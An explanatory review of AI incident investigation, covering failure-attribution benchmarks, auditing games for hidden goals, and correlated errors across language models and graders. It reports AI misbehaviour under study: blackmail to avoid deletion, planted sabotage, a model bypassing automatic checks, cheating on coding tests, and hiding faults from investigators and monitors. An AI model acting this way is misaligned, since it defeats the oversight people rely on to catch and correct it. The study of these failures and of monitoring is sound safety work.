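So far, two investigators have counted as failing only if both miss the case. This is correct if a person follows up every flag. If the developer instead goes with the majority, as N-version programming does, hard cases raise the failure rate much more. The next table uses the same illustrative numbers, with all the investigators drawn from one population.

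| Investigators | Missed if any flag counts | Missed by a majority vote | Majority vote, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 9.4% | 0.8% |

A majority vote of three barely improves on a single investigator, and a vote of five does slightly worse than a vote of three. On a hard case, each investigator is wrong 80% of the time, so adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely. With very many voters, the majority would be wrong on every hard case and no easy ones, or 10% of all cases. Eckhardt and Lee identified this effect. Adding versions makes the vote worse wherever θ is above 0.5, so reliability can decline beyond a certain number of versions.

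Under majority voting, investigators with different weaknesses can miss more cases than identical ones. Suppose A and B always miss one group of cases, B and C a second, and A and C a third, with each group making up 5% of all cases. Each investigator misses 10% of cases, but the majority misses all three groups, or 15%. Three copies of A would miss only 10%. If one investigator's flag is enough, the varied team misses nothing, because C catches the first group, A the second, and B the third.

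Following up every transcript that any investigator flags creates extra work. If each of five investigators wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, and these errors are independent, people have to follow up 23% of the harmless transcripts, compared with about 0.1% under a majority vote. The extra work is clearly worthwhile for a few serious incidents, but in a search of millions of transcripts it could take up all the time people have for reading the real cases.

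### How well the analogy holds

Judging an action afterwards is a different task from taking it, so the two difficulty functions need not match. An investigator may know that data left the machine or that a victim complained, and it can spend longer on a decision the agent made quickly. Hindsight should make many cases easier. Suppose it halves the investigator's failure rate on hard cases, from 0.8 to 0.4. Its average miss rate falls to 5.8%, but it still misses 33% of the incidents. Hindsight solves the problem only if it helps most with the cases the acting model gets wrong. It probably does if the agent overlooked something, but is less likely to if both models misunderstand what counts as permission in the same way.

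Shared lineage could make matters worse than in the worked example, which treats the two models as separate draws. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extend the theory to programs whose development had something in common, such as a correction to the specification that went to both teams. The result gains a third term, the average covariance that the shared influences create on each individual input:

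P(both fail) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + E[Cov(θA, θB given the input)]

In the last term, θA and θB vary with how the shared influences turned out. For language models, a shared influence might be the base model. Suppose θ = 0.8 on a hard case means training has an 80% chance of leaving a blind spot there. Two models trained separately both have the blind spot with probability 0.64. If a shared base model determines whether they have it, that probability rises to 0.8. With the shared base model, the three terms add up to 0.0096 + 0.0548 + 0.016 = 0.080, and the investigator misses 82% of the incidents instead of 66%.

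Shared influences aren't always harmful, because correcting an error in a common specification makes every program better. Salako and Strigini consider two programs that come from the same kind of process and are tested on the same set of cases. They show that giving each team its own set, chosen in the same way, leaves the individual programs as reliable on average and can only reduce their shared failures. Dropping the tests would also remove the shared influence, but it would probably make both programs worse.

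A developer can estimate part of this by running one model many times on cases with known answers, which measures how much its answers vary from run to run. Learning which blind spots a newly trained model would have requires comparing models with different training. The theory's results are also averages over many possible programs, so a particular pair can be much better or worse than the formulas suggest.

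The calculations count an investigator as either right or wrong. If the question is whether a transcript contains an attack, two wrong answers are always identical, so comparing them won't reveal the error. But investigators who are asked to explain a cause can be wrong in different ways. One might blame an ambiguous instruction and another a faulty tool, and their disagreement would at least prompt a person to look again. The 66% figure is therefore too pessimistic for causes, unless the investigators share a misconception that leads them to the same wrong explanation.

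The theory also does not account for intent. It assumes that cases arrive at fixed rates that do not depend on the programs. A model that could predict what its investigator tends to overlook might choose those actions on purpose, and almost all its incidents would then be hard cases. An investigator that recognised the wrongdoing and hid it could fail on even the easiest case, so a low miss rate in ordinary tests would not protect against deliberate concealment.

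## How well does a single AI investigator find what went wrong?

The worked example in the previous section assumed that an investigator misses about one case in ten, but the measured accuracy of AI investigators depends heavily on the question. In tests with known answers, models can often tell which agent in a team caused a failure, but they usually fail to find the exact step where a long run went wrong. These tests assume that the investigator is trying to find the answer. A later section covers models that give false labels on purpose.

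### Naming the agent and the step at fault

In a failure attribution test, the investigator reads the transcript of a team of agents that failed a task, then names the agent and the step responsible. The first benchmark of this kind, Who&When, was released in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites early scores of 51% to 54% for naming the agent and about 13% for naming the step.

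Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on part of the same benchmark. The short transcripts average nine steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short | Right step, short | Right agent, long | Right step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
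| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Guessing at random among 29 steps would be right about 3% of the time, so these models clearly use information in the transcripts. But even the best model named the wrong step in most of the long transcripts. The percentages come from only 28 long transcripts, which is too few to rank the models. Opus 4.8 got 11 right, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but gave it far more time and computing power than this test did.

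Part of the difficulty may be that prompting doesn't draw out everything a model has worked out about a fault. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to pick out the faulty step from the activations of small open-weight models. With the best prompt, one seven-billion-parameter model found the faulty step in 14% of short transcripts, while the classifier found it in 48%. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples that the prompted model never saw. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from learning where faults usually occur in these transcripts, rather than from what the model had worked out about each one.

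Investigators also do better with fuller records. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and saved what each agent was shown as well as what it wrote. An investigator that saw only the agents' outputs named the right agent in 54% of runs and the right step in 17%. With the full record, including a description of the system, it named them correctly in 66% and 30%. An investigator needs to know what information an agent had as well as what it did. For example, if an agent reports a wrong date that another agent gave it, the mistake began earlier.

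The 30% also depends on knowing the correct answer to the original task. Without it, the figure falls to 26%.

Faults near the start of a run can be especially hard to find. In one of the three systems, whose agents often stop and revise their plan, investigators found 52% of the faults in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad assumption made early may cause no visible trouble until much later. In the other two systems, accuracy hardly varied with the position of the fault.

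Most faults start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a close reading of 95 failed runs, reports that the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed. So the evidence was often there for an investigator to find, although the agents rarely acted on it.

### When the answer key is wrong

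Investigators score low partly because people disagree about which step is at fault. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows Who&When in choosing the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues choose the step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent makes up a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the first agent is at fault under the first definition and the checker is at fault under the second. Both answers are reasonable, but a benchmark counts only one as correct.

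*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers 88 Who&When runs. In 37 of them, the fault entered before the step that the benchmark labels as decisive, so an investigator that traced the fault to its origin would get no credit. Labels that name an agent and a step also can't describe 45% of the failures in the long transcripts, where the model provider's content filter crashed the run and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

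Some newer datasets use AI models to produce their answer keys. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to choose the faulty step in 1,496 failed runs. All three models agreed on 766 runs and two of the three agreed on another 346, and the researchers accepted the majority answer in both groups. People reviewed the remaining 384. This saves a lot of labour, but it repeats the mistake of the early N-version experiments that treated agreement between programs as proof of correctness. If the models all make the same mistake, their wrong answer goes into the answer key, and an investigator that identifies the right step is marked wrong.

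### Finding a fault that someone planted

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. Because the group created the fault deliberately, there is no dispute about the right answer. The investigator usually questions the model directly, so the task is closer to a safety check before release than to reading the transcript of an incident.

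*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of these games. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Some versions flattered every user, for example, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It had ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

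Haiku succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a helper model write many passages of plain text for the model under investigation to continue, which sometimes exposed what that model had learned in training. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The hardest models to investigate had learned it from example conversations and had then been trained with a penalty for confessing. On those models, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

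Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier than a real investigation, where a developer needs one explanation it can act on. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably score higher. The study did not test people on the same task, so the 58% can't be compared with a human investigator's score.

In an earlier game in 2025, Anthropic asked four teams of researchers to find a hidden objective in a model, and three succeeded. Anthropic then gave the same problem to an AI investigator, which solved it in 13% of attempts, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The people did better, but four teams are a tiny sample, and a team of people isn't directly comparable with a single run of a model. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator, which may have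 inflated its score.

That investigator relied partly on searching the model's training data, which an outside investigator would rarely have. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports on a later version of the game, in which the investigator could use a tool that translates activations into words. It occasionally succeeded without the training data. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, gives a success rate of 12% to 15%, four to five times the rate for the comparison methods.

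A blind test at Anthropic provides the clearest evidence for keeping a person involved. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly, while the auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

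The auditor had in fact found good evidence against the other two. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of notes into a summary. The harmless models also behaved erratically, so the saboteurs' average scores didn't stand out. The researcher found the sabotage by opening the transcripts with the highest scores. This suggests that having someone read the worst transcripts as well as the summary would be an easy precaution in real investigations. The test was fairly easy, though, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

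### How investigators waste good evidence

AI investigators often stop at the first explanation. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the investigator tended to fixate on early hypotheses, which is why pooling separate runs helped so much. Sheshadri and colleagues saw something similar when they gave Haiku summaries of earlier conversations with the model under investigation. With the summaries, Haiku questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and half of those runs used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Haiku did slightly worse with the summaries (30.9%) than without them (35.5%).

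Investigators also accept plausible explanations that don't quite fit. One planted behaviour was growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy (a tendency to please the user). In another test, a tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest. The altered model often confessed to faults it didn't have. Investigators wasted time following up these confessions, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

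Having the right clue isn't enough either. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool that examined the model's activations gave a strong hint by identifying the format of programming-contest inputs and outputs, but the investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Investigators can check a proposed explanation fairly easily, but they often fail to propose the right one.

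What an investigator is told beforehand can greatly change its findings. In *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), auditor models invented coding tasks to see whether another model would cheat on them, and graders scored the cheating from 1 to 10. For one pair of models, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the other model taking a related test. A short summary of that test, without transcripts, produced most of the increase across the pairs. In some pairs, showing the auditor a real software project lowered the average score, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3. The model under investigation was the same each time, so when an auditor finds nothing, that result may reflect the auditor's instructions more than the model's behavior.

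### Sorting incident reports

Models do best at the simpler job of sorting written accounts of incidents into categories. MIT's AI Incident Tracker does this with reports from a public database. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers and eight models classified ten incidents in five ways, including how severe the harm was and whether it was intentional. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer for each item.

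On three of the five classifications, several models matched these final answers at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The models had most trouble with the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, where four of the eight did worse than chance. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications.

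This is encouraging, but matching the human level here is easier than it sounds. If two reviewers agree on 60% of items and settle each disagreement by adopting one of their two answers, they match the final answers 80% of the time on average. A model that matches 60% of the final answers has reached the "human level" of agreement but is 20 points behind the average reviewer. That comparison favors the reviewers a little, because they wrote the final answers themselves. A third reviewer who wasn't part of the discussion would be a better standard.

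The researchers also tested their new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. MIT plans a larger study with separate incidents for testing.

Models do less well at classifying causes from transcripts. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Claude Opus 5 read 50 transcripts of agents doing research, and experts labelled the same runs. On a similar scale, its agreement with the experts was 0.62 for the broad category of cause and 0.53 for the specific patterns of failure. A broad category may be enough to decide which team should investigate, but fixing the problem usually requires more detail.

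### Why a cause is harder to find than a bad action

Anyone can confirm from a good record that an agent deleted a file. Explaining why it did so requires a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, and the transcript only records what did happen. People also find causes harder to identify. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators judging whether an agent had completed its task had agreement of 0.77 to 0.88. Experts working with Chen and colleagues had first-round agreement of 0.64, on a comparable scale, when they chose the step at fault.

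Motives are even harder to identify, because behavior that can look like self-preservation may depend largely on the wording of the prompt. In one widely used test, a model learns that it faces deletion and has the chance to blackmail someone. Claude Opus 4.1 chose blackmail in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

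An investigator that read only the original transcripts would see a threat followed by blackmail, and self-preservation would be the obvious explanation. The investigator can learn how much the instruction mattered only by changing it and rerunning the model. This is the main argument for model forensics, the study of why a model took a harmful or suspicious action.

The experiment doesn't completely clear the model, because the remaining 18% is unexplained and the instruction may have worked by bringing out a motive that was already there. The threat can matter too. In *AM-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro took harmful actions in 62% of runs when a scenario contained both a threat to the model and an opportunity to act on it. Removing either cut the rate to about 35%.

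A model's own account of its reasons is a poor substitute for rerunning it with changed inputs. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to spy on ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model raised concerns in the email in 65% of runs. It gave many reasons for doing so, and ethics was not the most frequent, but removing the ethical content from the files cut the rate to 35%, a far bigger effect than any other single change had.

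Disclosure also depended on the recipient. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, but in only 23% when writing to a regulator. Ethics doesn't explain this difference, since the regulator could have done something about the abuse. The model seems to have been influenced by whether the reader had money at stake. An investigator that relied on the chain of thought would probably have missed this.

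Changing one thing at a time can also mislead. Singh and Kroiz found that moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference until they had removed several stronger influences, so a single test would have wrongly ruled out the country as an influence. In other cases, an edit changes more than the investigator intended, so the result has several possible explanations.

There is no ground truth for a model's motives, so researchers look for agreement among several independent tests. *Model Incrimination* applies this approach to six situations in which models behave suspiciously. In one, automatic checks blocked Kimi K2 Thinking from saving its work to a project because the project already contained many errors. The model sometimes bypassed the checks instead of fixing the errors. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests that it was avoiding effort.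 The researchers found no signs that the model knew its user would object, but they couldn't rule this out because their tests might have missed that knowledge.

People designed these experiments and used models mainly to run and score them. Anthropic's experiments on its own incidents (described in a later section) used the same basic method. There is much less evidence on whether an AI investigator can choose the right experiment by itself. Chen and colleagues let an AI investigator rerun an agent system from each step it suspected and check whether the outcome changed. Its accuracy in finding the faulty step rose only from 30% to 33%. It mostly tested one step at a time, so it could easily have missed causes that only matter in combination.

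## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A single AI investigator misses a lot, and tests with known answers suggest that a model from another company would often miss the same things. When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance, even if different companies built them. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because the models are alike or because some questions are hard for every model. In the second case, switching to another company's model won't help much.

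### Two ways to measure shared mistakes

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, each with four options. Both get five questions right, each gets one right that the other gets wrong, and both get the remaining three wrong. On two of those three, they choose the same wrong option.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. Here the figure is 67%, whereas choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. The measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't reflect how often both models are wrong on the same question. It is also useless for yes-or-no verdicts, because two wrong answers always match.

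Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It counts all agreement, right or wrong, and corrects for the amount that the models' accuracies alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two models in the example agree on seven questions out of ten, so observed agreement is 0.7. Each is right 60% of the time. If they were independent, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. They would choose the same wrong option on a third of that 16%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.413, and CAPA is (0.7 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) = 0.49. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

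The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option. Two models that split their probability about evenly between the same two options therefore count as partly agreeing, even if they choose different ones.

CAPA also has a weakness, which Tieman and Markou (2026) point out in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. CAPA counts agreement on right answers, while people who add a second model for safety care about failures. If the two models in the example had chosen different wrong options whenever both were wrong, CAPA would still be 0.15, even though they had never made the same mistake.

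### The two large studies of 2025

Kim and colleagues used the published answers of hundreds of models on Hugging Face's leaderboard and Stanford's, which is called HELM. Both use multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
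| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the models' ratings with their own. The models' errors were again strongly correlated. This is weaker evidence because such ratings are subjective, as the researchers acknowledge, and a rater with unusual taste would make all the models look wrong in the same direction.

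The study then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points.

Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers more often than two models of average accuracy, by about 13 percentage points on HELM and 5 points on Hugging Face. A model that far above average is usually more accurate than about five-sixths of the models. So two of the best models from different companies may agree on wrong answers more often than two mediocre models from the same company.

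Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more alike. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using a different network design (Mamba instead of the usual transformer) might not be enough to eliminate the trend.

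The same paper reports that when a stronger model learned from answers written by a weaker one, it improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. Across 12 pairs of models, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy.

Goel and colleagues warn that their results are correlations, and that nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it worse. They also had to use multiple-choice questions, because free text, which is what an investigation usually produces, is much harder to compare.

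Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the problem in another way. Both measures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, but exam writers base wrong options on mistakes people are likely to make. On the median hard finance exam question in *FinExam-10K* (2026), 92% of the wrong answers went to a single option, compared with about 60% if models had chosen among the wrong options at random. The paper cautions that the design of the questions could explain this without any common cause inside the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but a class of law students might do much the same.

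### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) presents the most serious challenge. It reanalyses the two leaderboards from Kim and colleagues' study, which Garg co-wrote, using a statistical model from educational testing that gives every question its own difficulty. With difficulty included, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of language models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

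This effect can be large. The made-up investigators from the section on the difficulty function each miss 2% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and nothing connects them except that the same cases are hard for both. Their CAPA is 0.62, higher than in the ten-question example above. A high CAPA therefore doesn't show that two models have anything in common beyond the task.

Goel and colleagues had considered this objection. They found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty didn't explain their trend. Jo and colleagues' test is more direct because it checks whether models agree more than predicted after difficulty is taken into account.

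However, a second experiment by Jo and colleagues weakens their challenge. Nobody knows how hard a question is for a language model, so the researchers estimated it from the models' answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, those models looked almost independent, which is hard to believe. This happened because the method classifies a question as hard if all the included models fail on it. As the researchers added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared.

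The same thing happened with simple programs that predict people's incomes. Forty programs built with one method looked independent until the researchers added programs built with other methods. So if nearly all leading models share a blind spot, this method will attribute their shared mistakes to hard questions. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They say they can't tell which explanation is right for HELM.

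Two models can miss the same incident because they learned from the same data or because the case is hard. The damage is the same either way, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Adding a model trained on different data can correct errors that come from shared training data, but a case that is hard for every model needs better evidence or a human investigator.

### Newer models and other kinds of question

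Most of the models in the 2025 studies are now out of date. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as graders choosing the better of two responses. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. When one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models that were right only 66% of the time.

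Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Adjusting for difficulty, measured by which pairs the small models got wrong, hardly changed the results. But the pairs that are hard for small models may not be the ones that are hard for Claude Opus 5, so this doesn't settle the dispute about difficulty.

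Mistakes in the answer key could produce much of this result. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of pairs, and the graders all judge those pairs correctly but are marked wrong. Suppose also that they make real errors independently, bringing each grader's total to 8%. Two graders would then appear to fail together about 6.5 times as often as independence predicts, even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key barely changed the correlation among weaker models, but those models make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect. Errors in the key account for a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models, which could also explain part of the trend in the 2025 studies.

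Two other studies avoid multiple choice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 when the analysis limited the influence of extreme questions. The models' estimates were too high or too low on the same questions, even without tempting answer options to steer them. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possible mistakes, and removing them changed the results little. This is probably the cleanest evidence that models share mistakes, though it covers only small models.

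*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of this correlation would exist even if the models had no flaws in common, because events are partly luck. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even two perfect forecasters would make identical errors.

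Tieman and Markou tried to correct for tempting wrong answers. They gave 38 models, including GPT-5.6, questions from ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' choices to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs still made the same mistakes more often than these estimates predicted, though some of the excess could come from hard questions because the correction uses each model's overall error rate. The excess was about half as large among models whose ordinary writing had the least structure in common. The researchers measured this by how well a file compression program could shrink two texts together. The relationship was weak, but it went in the same direction on all ten benchmarks.

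### Programs written by language models

In 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the launch interceptor experiment with language models as the programmers. They used 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case acceptance test. When run on a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

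That excess looks small compared with the tenfold excess of 1986, but voting gave worse results. The table gives average failures per million inputs. The figure expected if the agents failed independently is calculated from the published failure counts.

| Programmers | One version | Vote of three | Vote of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 702 | 37 | 1.1 |
| Coding agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | 0.3 |

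Voting cut the students' failures 19-fold but the agents' failures only threefold. The counts for groups of three imply that 18 of the 21 programs that ever failed did so on the same 419 inputs. The main cause was the circle mistake described earlier, which appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by models from several companies.

None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, and it did help in their experiment, where 68% of the possible groups of three programs never failed. But the experiment covers only one problem, and a single mistake accounts for most of the result.

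Nogueira and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests. The remaining programs solved their problems completely 88% of the time on average. A vote among three programs raised this to 90% and a vote among five to 91%, a little over two-fifths of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

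Using different models helped most. Votes among three programs written by the same model achieved 27% of the possible improvement, compared with 44% when the programs came from at least two models. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped. Even so, the best pair of models was right 97% of the time, slightly less often than the best single model, GPT-OSS, at 98%.

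Programs that failed in different ways could also share the same mistake. For one problem about connected regions on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored the layout. Similarly, two models used as investigators may miss different incidents because of the same misunderstanding.

Nogueira and colleagues' results also differ from the 2025 trend, because their stronger models' failures were less like those of the other models. Part of this difference comes from how they measure overlap. Suppose a strong program fails one test out of ten, and a weak program fails five, including that one. All of the strong program's failures are shared, but the pair scores only 1. Two weak programs that fail the same five tests score 3. But the voting results agree with the scores, so the difference is probably real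 to some extent. The study left out the largest models, and the trend may depend on the task.

### How models become related

Language models from competing companies have a lot in common even when no company has copied another. Developers train them on much of the same public web text, so an error that is common online can reach all of them. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained eight small language models, mostly from different developers, on the same financial news and found that correlated errors were widespread. The models shared both their training examples and their general design, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

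Another of their experiments used eight programs that predicted house prices, each missing a different piece of information. The programs' errors were still correlated, most strongly when the missing information was unimportant. By the same logic, withholding information from one of two investigators makes their errors differ only if that information is important.

Different models can also be built from the same base model. A company that can't afford to train a large model from scratch can download an open-weight one and train it further, and its product may inherit the original's blind spots. When Hossain and colleagues trained two graders from the same base with the same method, changing only the random starting point, the graders' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

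Looser relationships, such as belonging to the same model family, predict shared mistakes less reliably. On one dataset, graders from the same family had slightly less correlated errors than graders from different families, but on another their errors were more correlated. The study of numerical estimates found no measurable difference.

Synthetic data is a third link. Developers increasingly train models on model-written text, which is now also common on web pages. In distillation, a developer deliberately trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), which can connect models that carry different companies' names. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on outputs from its own R1 model. If the teacher's outputs present a shortcut as normal, the student is likely to learn to do the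 same.

A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained a second copy of the original model on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the numbers. The effect generally vanished when teacher and student had different base models. Filtering a teacher's outputs may therefore be a poor safeguard when both models come from the same family, though across families the main danger is probably the visible content of the outputs.

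Outsiders often can't trace these links. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 each missed about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from affecting their results. If one company trains on another's outputs, that precaution fails, and so does choosing an investigator from a rival company to avoid shared mistakes.

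### When graders favour similar models

If a grader shares mistakes with the model it grades, it will score that model too highly even if it doesn't favour it. Suppose a grader knows the right answer to 80% of questions, and the model it grades gets 60% right, all of them among the questions the grader knows. Both are wrong on the 20% the grader doesn't know. They choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, and the grader marks those answers correct. It therefore reports an accuracy of 72%, which is 12 points too high.

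Kim and colleagues saw this pattern when they used one model's answers to mark the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, sometimes by a lot if they came from the same company as the grader. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark free-text answers from 39 models. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right compared with the small Qwen model's 41%. Models more similar to the grader received higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. The graders had no answer key, so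 shared mistakes could explain all of these results.

Some graders may also prefer their own work for other reasons. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how predictable the grader finds a text, and a model's own writing is predictable to it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test with medical questions, every grader ranked its own answers higher than the other graders ranked them. The difference ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 places, and the two GPT models had the largest gaps. One of them, Terra, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. Its scores did not show the same preference. On a five-point scale, it gave its own answers 0.75 points less than other graders did, apparently because it marked all answers harshly.

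A grader that prefers its own answers might be right that they are better. Terra's answers, for example, were the second best overall. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 showed the largest apparent preference for its own choices, but nearly every other grader also rated those choices highly. The researchers found no significant self-preference on average across the ten graders after accounting for quality and for two graders that gave almost everything high marks. Individual graders still varied a lot, so some may favor their own answers.

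*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a better test for self-preference. The test uses only questions the grader got wrong and measures how often the grader prefers its own wrong answer to a better one. It then repeats the measurement with a wrong answer from another model of similar ability in place of the grader's own. If the grader prefers its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only the five-point difference is self-preference. The remaining 35% is ordinary error on hard questions, which a test without the second measurement would count as bias.

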